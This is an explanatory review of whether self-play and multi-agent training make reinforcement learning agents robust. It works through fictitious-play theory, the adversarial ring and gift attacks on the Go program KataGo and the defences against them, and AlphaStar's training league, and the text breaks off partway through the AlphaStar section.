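# Whether multi-agent and self-play training makes reinforcement learning agents more robust

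## What robustness means and why changing opponents might produce it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most current work, this rule is a neural network. The agent's environment is everything it acts on and everything that determines its reward. This includes any other players, as well as things like the physics of a simulator or the walls of a maze.

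An agent never meets most possible situations in training. The situations it does meet, and how often it meets them, make up its training distribution. An agent is robust if it still performs well outside that distribution, when the opponents, partners or conditions are new. Agents are often not robust, and one proposed remedy is to keep changing what they train on. The simplest way to do this is to add other learning agents to the environment.

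*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that when other agents are also learning, the environment looks non-stationary to each agent. The same move in the same position can win early in training and lose later because the opponent has changed. This normally makes training harder, since standard single-agent methods assume a fixed environment. The hope behind multi-agent training is that changing opponents also make agents more robust.

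### Learning to beat one opponent

Pong, an early table-tennis video game, illustrates the problem with a fixed opponent. In the Atari version, a short script moves the opposing paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat this script more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the script could not return. The paper mapped which parts of the screen influenced the agent's choices and found that, while lining up the shot, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle. It barely needed to watch the ball because the ball and the opponent both moved deterministically.

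*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) later reported a stranger shortcut. The script keeps the opposing paddle roughly level with the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly as informative as the ball's, and agents had learned to use the paddle as their guide. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, a high-scoring agent failed even to catch the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores also fall when the opposing paddle freezes after returning the ball, a change that should make the game easier. Importance maps had not exposed the shortcut because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, which looked sensible.

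The shortcut did not hurt the agent's performance against the only opponent it faced in training. Adding a second opponent that moved differently would have made the shortcut hurt performance substantially, which is the basic intuition for varying opponents.

### Four kinds of robustness

Researchers test several different things under the name of robustness, and an agent can pass one test while failing another.

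The most common test uses held-out opponents, which the agent never met in training. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained on one baseline opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained against copies of itself. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017), a strong training opponent did not make up for a lack of variety. The study used attacker-defender games whose optimal attack is known. A defender trained against this optimal attacker coped less well with an unfamiliar style of attack than a defender trained against an attacker that was still learning.

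A harsher test uses an adversary, an agent trained to make another agent fail. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that freezing the policy under test turns the game into a single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for a strategy that beats it. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that the search did not find a weakness within its budget. Superhuman Go programs fail this test against adversaries that are otherwise quite weak players.

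In cooperative tasks, the newcomer is a partner and does not try to exploit the agent. The agent can still fail badly because it has learned habits that the partner does not share. This happens to agents trained by self-play in the cooking game Overcooked when they play with new partners.

Finally, the physical or task conditions may change, such as a heavier robot, a different maze or a new rule. Researchers usually run this test zero-shot, without further training. Blüml and colleagues tested agents this way on Atari games with changes that mostly make the game easier, such as stopping all the cars on the road that a chicken has to cross. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games compared. Agents trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that held up comparatively well in these tests, lost more than half their performance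 on 10 of the 15.

An agent can do well on one of these tests and poorly on others. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a network that learned a fighting game by playing old copies of itself. At two major tournaments, it did well against every professional who agreed to play, none of whom it had trained against. But it was weak against a degenerate strategy that no competent player would normally use, and it played much worse with a different character or on a different stage.

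### Copies, past copies and leagues

Self-play is training in which the other players are current or past copies of the learning agent. In its simplest form, the opponent is always the latest copy. This requires few resources, and the opponent is never hopelessly strong or hopelessly weak. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a beginner facing an expert footballer, who would dominate play so much that the beginner would hardly touch the ball. With copies, the difficulty rises as the learner improves. When challenges keep getting harder because the other agents are learning too, researchers call the sequence an autocurriculum.

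A learner that trains only against its latest copy can overfit to that policy, forget how to beat earlier ones, and cycle through the same strategies. Fictitious self-play replaces the latest copy with a mixture of the agent's past versions, but many of these are too weak to teach the current agent anything. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual correction, prioritized fictitious self-play, which selects past opponents based on results and favours the more challenging ones. A league goes further and keeps a pool of differently trained opponents, some of which may exist only to find weaknesses. The best-known example is the StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

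### Equilibrium and exploitability

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, there is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from training an agent against its past versions.

Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player. A mixed strategy $x$ assigns a probability to each of that player's actions, and $y$ does the same for the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing alone. Every finite game has at least one. In the two-player zero-sum case every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected payoff $v$, the value of the game. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the value minus the worst payoff that any opponent can inflict on it:

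$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_{y}\, x^{\top} A\, y$$

An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. It does not lose on average to any opponent, even one that knows the strategy in advance and has prepared the best possible reply. This is as strong as robustness to opponents can be, and it covers both held-out players and adversaries. However, it only protects against losing. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against both a champion and a child who always plays rock. A policy that specializes in one weak opponent will usually beat that opponent by more than an equilibrium strategy would.

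Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is a simple procedure for finding such a strategy. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in any finite two-player zero-sum game the exploitability of the two averages falls to zero. (Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that where a game has many equilibria the average may wander among them for ever. For robustness this is harmless, because every one of them is unexploitable.)

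### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so that the value of the game is 0.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to the best reply against its latest copy cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version plays one fixed action, so the right opponent beats it in every round. Its worst payoff is −1 and its exploitability is therefore 1, however long it trains. A chart of wins against the previous version would still look like steady progress, because each version always beats its predecessor. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2019) proves that a population still ends in a periodic cycle even if only part of it switches to the current best reply at each step.

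Now suppose both players use fictitious play, starting with rock and breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, paper would have earned 1 point in total and scissors 0, so both players choose paper again. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are level at 1, and the tie goes to paper. After a third paper, scissors leads 2 to 1, so the players switch to scissors. They play it for five rounds, then rock for seven, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before. According to Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, after $9k^2$ rounds each player has played rock $3k^2-2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2+2k$ times, and the best reply to that whole record would have gained $2k$ points.

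| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

At these points the exploitability equals $2/(3\sqrt{t})$ after $t$ rounds. Cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Only the average of each player's past replies becomes safe. After 900 rounds, each player is about to play rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who faced only that current choice could win every round by playing paper. A team that wants the safety of the average has to deploy the average itself, for instance by drawing one of the stored past replies at random for each game. Robinson's theorem does not cover releasing only the newest network, even if that network was trained against a mixture of past versions.

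The learner that chases its latest copy also ends up with a history of one third each, but this matches the equilibrium only because the payoffs are symmetrical. Suppose rock against scissors is worth 2 points instead of 1. The equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The chasing learner still plays each move a third of the time, however long it trains, so an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per round against its average. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium on the same payoffs because it replies to the whole record as well as averaging over it.

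### Where the guarantee lapses

Robinson's theorem assumes that each player can list every strategy and find the exact best reply. Nobody can do that for StarCraft or a driving simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a version of fictitious self-play that uses learned approximations instead. Reinforcement learning searches for the best reply, and supervised learning fits a policy to the average of past behaviour. The theory allows imperfect replies as long as they keep improving, but this is not guaranteed in general with a neural network and a finite amount of training. The network may also generalize wrongly from one position to another, an error that cannot arise when each action has its own entry in a table.

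Even with exact replies, convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as it does in rock-paper-scissors, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Wang refuted the version of the conjecture without ties, using a ten-action game where the error shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Then, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, a game where it shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k = 8$ has 76 actions, and halving the error there takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games are contrived, and convergence may well be faster in real ones. Better choices of training opponent also help. Cloud and colleagues have each player reply to a blend of the opponent's average and the opponent's expected next move, and in rock-paper-scissors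 the error then falls as $1/t$. Still, eventual convergence is a weak basis for expecting much from any particular training run.

Exploration is a separate problem. An agent can only learn to counter strategies it encounters, and copies of itself may never use certain strategies, including very simple ones. The Super Smash Bros. study suggests this explanation for its agent's odd weakness. Training against a mixture of a thousand past versions doesn't help if none of them used the missing strategy.

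A Nash equilibrium is a much less useful target with three or more players. It rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, but if two of the others change at once, or follow a different equilibrium, the remaining player has no guaranteed minimum score. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program for both chess-like and poker-like games, calls the guarantee "less meaningful" outside two-player zero-sum games and considers only those. Fictitious play also need not converge in general; Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1963.

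Games with identical interests are an exception, and Moon lists them among those in which fictitious play reaches an equilibrium. But reaching an equilibrium in self-play does not ensure that an agent will do well with new partners. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria, so one pair of agents may learn to keep left and another pair to keep right. If a driver from one pair then meets a driver from the other, both score zero, although each is playing its half of a perfect solution. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

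### Variety and change

Multi-agent training tends to provide both variety, meaning that the agent meets many different opponents or situations over the whole of training, and change, meaning that what it meets differs from one week to the next. Training can also provide one without much of the other. An experimenter who collects fifty opponents and shuffles them evenly from the first day provides variety without change. Self-play against the latest copy provides constant change, but perhaps very little variety at any given moment.

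The theory above supports variety in opponents, but Robinson's result does not show that change itself helps. In fictitious play, the newest reply enters the average with a weight of one part in $t+1$, so after 900 rounds each new reply shifts the average by about a tenth of a percent. The training distribution therefore changes less and less, and the guarantee applies as it settles.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment in which two agents competed to paint tiles on a 10-by-10 grid, each training against the other's latest policy. After 8,000 episodes, one agent won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Throughout the decline, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because both were adapting to each other, so the usual progress chart did not show the problem. When Singh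 replaced the partner with the random opponent in a fifth of the episodes, the win rate against the random opponent after 12,000 episodes averaged 77.1% over ten runs.

The opponent had been changing all along, and adding one that never changed, the random mover, repaired the damage. The evidence is thin, however, because the game is a toy and the collapse comes from a single run. More seriously, the random mover was by then part of the training, so 77.1% is no longer a score against a held-out opponent. Singh's paper also wrongly describes the collapsed pair as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies, when the two agents had adapted to each other without reaching equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy could not lose most of its games to any opponent, let alone to a random mover.

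Changing opponents during training might still help, apart from the variety it adds. It may present challenges in a useful order, as an autocurriculum does, or keep a policy from settling too early into one habit. It may just as well make the agent forget what it learned against earlier opponents. Most experiments cannot separate the effect of change from that of variety, because they compare training against one fixed opponent with training against a population that is both varied and changing. The 2017 attacker-defender experiment has this limitation. A clean test would keep the same set of opponents or tasks and vary only the order in which the agent meets them.

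The source of the variation matters too. Copies of the agent are easy to make and always of suitable strength, but they tend to share its blind spots. Other learners can have different aims. For example, an opponent may be rewarded for exposing the agent's weaknesses, or a generator may build mazes or push a simulated robot off balance. Communities of people provide recorded games and contributed tasks, with habits and quirks that a training process would be unlikely to produce. A recorded archive is fixed before training begins, so it offers variety but no change, while a community that keeps playing and contributing can offer both.

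## Go: superhuman programs that weak adversaries can beat

The board game Go shows that an agent can still have a large blind spot after learning from copies of itself. The strongest Go programs are far better than human professionals, but an opponent that loses to amateurs can beat them. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones never move, but when a player fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones, the whole group comes off the board.

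### How KataGo learns

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. It combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search explores lines of play, goes deeper into the promising ones, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

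KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of each game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

KataGo's network learns only from fairly recent games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that by June 2022 KataGo had generated 2.9 billion training samples and was training on the latest 68 million, about 2% of the total. This is much closer to self-play against the latest copy than to fictitious self-play. Wu does add some variety by hand, starting about 14% of the games from unusual positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

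### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. But those robots performed below human level, so they may have lost only because they were poor players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues targeted KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

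In their method, victim-play, the adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary has the same general design as KataGo, except that its search uses KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore needs to run KataGo's network on positions of its choosing, but doesn't need to see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access.

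The adversary's network starts out random and would learn little from losing to a superhuman opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary was winning often enough, they made the opponent stronger, first by using later versions and then by giving KataGo more search.

Their first adversary won through a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used, a few stray enemy stones could cancel KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of the games. The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, which exploited a much deeper weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer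 hardware.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training this adversary took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to about 10%.

The result also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player plays each colour equally often, the game's value is 0. KataGo lost 97.3% of games, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95, close to the value of 1 for a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock.

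### The ring

The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo then surrounds, forming a closed ring around the group. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which cannot escape and has few empty points left next to it. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last point, removes the entire ring, and wins the game.

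For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position that was winning for Black, but their own program, not KataGo, estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate correctly dropped to 1.7%.

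Amateurs, however, capture the group in the middle and beat the adversary, which is otherwise a very weak player. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and an amateur beats the adversary, which is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that games like Go have fewer such cycles as skill increases, but Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence that many are still possible at a superhuman level.

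People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, all strong programs from other developers. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never played either program before.

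### Starting self-play from attack positions

Wu responded by adding the attack to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games began from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. As players online found other versions of the attack, Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits.

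However, the protection did not extend far beyond the attacks in the training data. Wang and colleagues resumed training their adversary against the May 2023 network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues did the same against the December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of this special training, and their adversary won 65% of games.

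They found a second weakness, the gift attack, by restarting training from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input.

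In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, where it had previously won 91%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the new network, using the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

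### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Writing out positions by hand is slow and only covers attacks that someone has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated both attack and defence, using a method they call iterated adversarial training. They started from the KataGo network of June 2022 and trained it against the original adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then froze this defender, trained the adversary to beat it, and repeated the cycle until they had a ninth defender and a ninth adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the other 82% in ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength.

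Each defender quickly learned to beat its current adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries, including the original one, losing only a low single-digit percentage of games. The researchers attribute these retained skills to the training window, which was large enough to hold the games from every round. That is a benefit of accumulating games against varied opponents, and it does not show that the changing sequence of opponents helped in itself.

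The ninth adversary, which had trained against the final defender, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. It again formed a ring, this time around a very small group. The researchers also trained two more adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders. One built long rings out of bamboo joints, pairs of stones that are normally very hard to cut apart. The other passed several times at the start of the game and then also tried to form a ring. At 512 visits, the first won 81% of games and the second won 91%.

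These all look like the same trick to a human player, and anyone who can stop one can stop the rest. The defenders trained on thousands of ring games but did not learn a general way to stop them. The training also made them somewhat weaker at ordinary play. Undefended KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

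KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it analysed the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Recognizing a ring requires looking at all of it. A vision transformer lets every part of the board directly influence every other part, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own self-play games.

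At 32,768 visits, the transformer's estimated strength is just below the highest rating any human has held. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after its opponent chose the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which self-play had not removed. Wu fixed it by adding positions from that opening to the training, but the transformer had trained without them.

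The transformer was still vulnerable to the ring attack. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. That adversary plays so badly that it should never win. After 409 GPU-days of further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The table below shows the win rates of Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries for different amounts of search by the defender. The adversaries always used 600 visits. The last column compares each adversary's entire training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the defender's.

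| Defender | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Oblong ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth defender | Small ring (ninth adversary) | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth defender | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
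| Ninth defender | Ring after opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% is high mostly because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 41,000 for the KataGo network of May 2024, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

### What the defences did achieve

Defending against any one attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Wu's hand-written positions also stopped each known attack with a tiny fraction of the training games.

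The defences also made new attacks harder, mainly when the defender searched a lot. Against 4,096 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary's win rate had stalled at 4% when the researchers stopped training it at 1,401 GPU-days. The original adversary won 97% of games at that setting against undefended KataGo, after 2,223 GPU-days of training. Against only 256 visits, however, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary needed to reach that rate against undefended KataGo. This is a serious weakness for a superhuman program, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to surpass the best humans.

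The ninth adversary beats the ninth defender even at high search, although the adversary never trained against more than 512 visits. Progress in training adversaries is also hard to predict, so an attack that has stalled may still succeed. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

### How far self-play is to blame

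Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is the likely cause. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning has little incentive to explore. It may learn a rule for judging whether a group is safe that works in all its self-play games but fails badly on rings. The same exploration problem limits fictitious play.

The researchers reach this suggestion by ruling out other explanations, but they have not ruled out all of them. The transformer result shows that a strong Go program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network under similar conditions, and it lost heavily to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so that attack did not depend on the architecture either. But both networks learned by self-play with tree search, so the experiment cannot show what a different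 training method would have done. The researchers also name deep learning in general as a possible cause. A much deeper transformer might do better, although this one failed even on small boards, where the whole position should be easier to process.

The nine rounds come closer to a test because they changed the opponents. If the only problem were that rings never came up in self-play, playing nearly a fifth of all games against a ring specialist should have solved it. The defenders learned to stop each ring but failed on the next, which suggests a problem with how the networks generalize from their training. But the opponents were far from diverse, since each adversary was developed from the previous one and all of them used rings. None of these experiments trained a Go program from the start against a broad league of opponents, and Tseng and colleagues list such methods as still to be tried.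 They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if finding new attacks required far fewer resources.

Limited search may explain some of these losses. A commenter on *Beyond the board*, an Alignment Forum post about these experiments, thought that the gift and bamboo-joint attacks looked like a horizon problem, in which the loss comes a few moves beyond what the program searches. The win rates of those two attacks fit this explanation, since they drop quickly when the defender searches more. It does not explain the oblong ring attack, which still wins 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine, who replicated several of the attacks by hand, noted that the gift attack pays off within a small, fixed number of moves, whereas in a ring attack the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

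So self-play is a plausible cause of the blind spot, and it clearly did not remove it. In both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, vulnerability to the ring appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as training went on, even though the programs became stronger against ordinary opponents.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. Its training site lists several larger or better-trained networks, including two from March and April 2026 made in collaboration with the company ZhiziGo. By then volunteers had contributed more than 93 million training games. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo released networks based on transformers later in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often.

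None of this is much evidence of robustness to adversaries. The strength ratings on KataGo's site come from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness they all share would hardly show up there. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and its successors may be more or less vulnerable. The move to transformers alone is also little reason for optimism, given how their own transformer fared. They mention a 2024 study in which a network combining transformer and convolutional designs handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but was still vulnerable.

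### Removing moves from card players

The 2020 robot experiments already showed that self-play can leave agents brittle in games other than Go. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a different kind of attack in small versions of poker. The adversary deletes one of the agent's legal moves, such as the option to raise, at chosen moments, but makes no moves of its own. The agents first learned by self-play with all their moves available. Training then alternated between the agent, which kept learning under the restrictions, and the adversary, which adjusted its choice of deletions.

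In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, an agent that had been close to breaking even lost 1.17 points per hand when moves disappeared at random and 2.57 when the adversary chose them. In a version with 40 cards, the losses were 0.63 and 3.00. The adversary's larger effect was not simply due to deleting more moves. When Kujur removed moves at random in exactly as many situations as the adversary had, the losses were less than half as large. Training with random deletions did not clearly help. Agents that trained with a set of random restrictions lost 2.64 points per hand to the adversary, against 2.45 for ordinary agents, a difference well within the margin of error.

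The study is a single-author preprint on small games, and its test differs from the Go experiments. The ring beats KataGo under the normal rules, but deleting moves changes the rules and would hurt even a perfect player. In the smallest game, Kuhn poker, each decision has only two options, so an adversary with no limit on its deletions leaves the agent no choice. Random deletion is then almost as harmful, with a loss of 0.92 compared with 0.98 for the adversary.

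Kujur also claims that self-play makes the damage worse, because the opponent keeps learning to exploit the missing moves. The evidence is weak. In Kuhn poker, the agent lost 0.975 points per hand against an opponent that kept learning and 0.841 against a frozen one, but the second figure has a margin of error of 0.36.

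## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io: leagues, latest-copy self-play and public tests

The Go experiments did not show whether training against a broad pool of opponents from the start would prevent blind spots such as the ring. DeepMind built such a pool for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and measured what each part contributed. But other programs have since done very well with a much simpler choice of opponents, and one topped a public ranking after training only against the latest copy of itself.

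### Why cycles call for a population

Suppose a strategy game has three possible plans: an early attack, a fast expansion of the economy, and a heavy defence. The attack beats expansion in 85% of games, expansion beats defence in 85%, and defence beats the attack in 55%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the winning plan's average scores in these matchups are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Each plan's rating is its average score against all three plans, counting 0 against itself. The attack is rated highest at 0.2, followed by expansion at 0 and defence at −0.2, even though the attack loses to defence in 55% of games.

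David Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the payoffs of symmetric two-player zero-sum games always split into a part that ratings capture and a part made of cycles. Let $P_{ij}$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and $f_i$ the average payoff of strategy $i$. Then

$$P_{ij} = (f_i - f_j) + C_{ij}$$

where every row of $C$ adds up to zero. Between attack and defence, the ratings favour the attack by 0.4, but the cyclic part favours defence by 0.5, which leaves defence ahead by 0.1. If $C$ were zero everywhere, beating the latest opponent would always be progress, and self-play against the latest copy would be enough. When $C$ is large, a learner can improve against one opponent while getting worse against others. It then needs training opponents from all around the cycle.

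In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the strategies in real games of skill form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. If this is right, a learner needs the most varied opponents at middling skill, and one that starts from competent human play may avoid some of the difficulty. The ring attack fits this account poorly, since KataGo is superhuman and still part of a cycle with amateurs.

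### Building a population one policy at a time

Policy-space response oracles, a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, builds a population of policies in a loop. The experimenter plays every pair of existing policies against each other to get a table of payoffs, then computes an equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of the existing policies. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to beat this mixture, and the new policy joins the population. The loop ends when the new policy cannot gain anything against the mixture.

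In the example above, suppose the population starts with only expansion. The best response is the attack, which is added to the population. The attack beats expansion, so the equilibrium of these two plans puts all its weight on the attack. The best response to that is defence, which is also added. The equilibrium of all three is 7/15 attack, 1/15 expansion and 7/15 defence, and no plan gains anything against it. Expansion had no weight one round earlier, but it returns because it beats an opponent who always defends, so a method that discarded beaten policies would have lost a plan the equilibrium needs.

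The same loop becomes fictitious self-play if the mixture gives every past policy equal weight, and self-play against the latest copy if it gives all the weight to the newest policy. The full method takes a lot of computation because each round needs a complete training run and more test games than the last. AlphaStar's league uses the same basic idea but trains many policies at once and replaces the equilibrium calculation with a simpler rule for choosing opponents.

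### AlphaStar starts from human games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They can see only what is near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why an agent is unlikely to discover good strategies on its own. Once it can fight well with ground units, its first attempts to use aircraft will make it lose more often. It would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance before aircraft helped it win. If the agent never learns this, neither will its copies, so self-play would not prepare it for an opponent who uses aircraft well.

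Training therefore started with 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. For each race, a network learned to predict the human player's next action, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks ranked above 84% of human players.

The reinforcement learning that followed also used the recordings. Training penalised agents whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the human-trained network. In some games, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as its first 20 buildings and units. Both measures kept the agents using a wide range of human strategies long after they could have narrowed to a few.

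### Three kinds of player

Twelve agents then trained in parallel for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all starting as copies of the network trained on human games. At intervals the system froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. The league had almost 900 players by the end.

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and against old main agents that they can no longer beat.

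A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents. When it wins too rarely to learn anything, it practises against their earlier versions, much as the Go adversary began with weak versions of KataGo. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, a frozen copy joins the league. The exploiter is then reset to the network trained on human games and searches for a weakness again.

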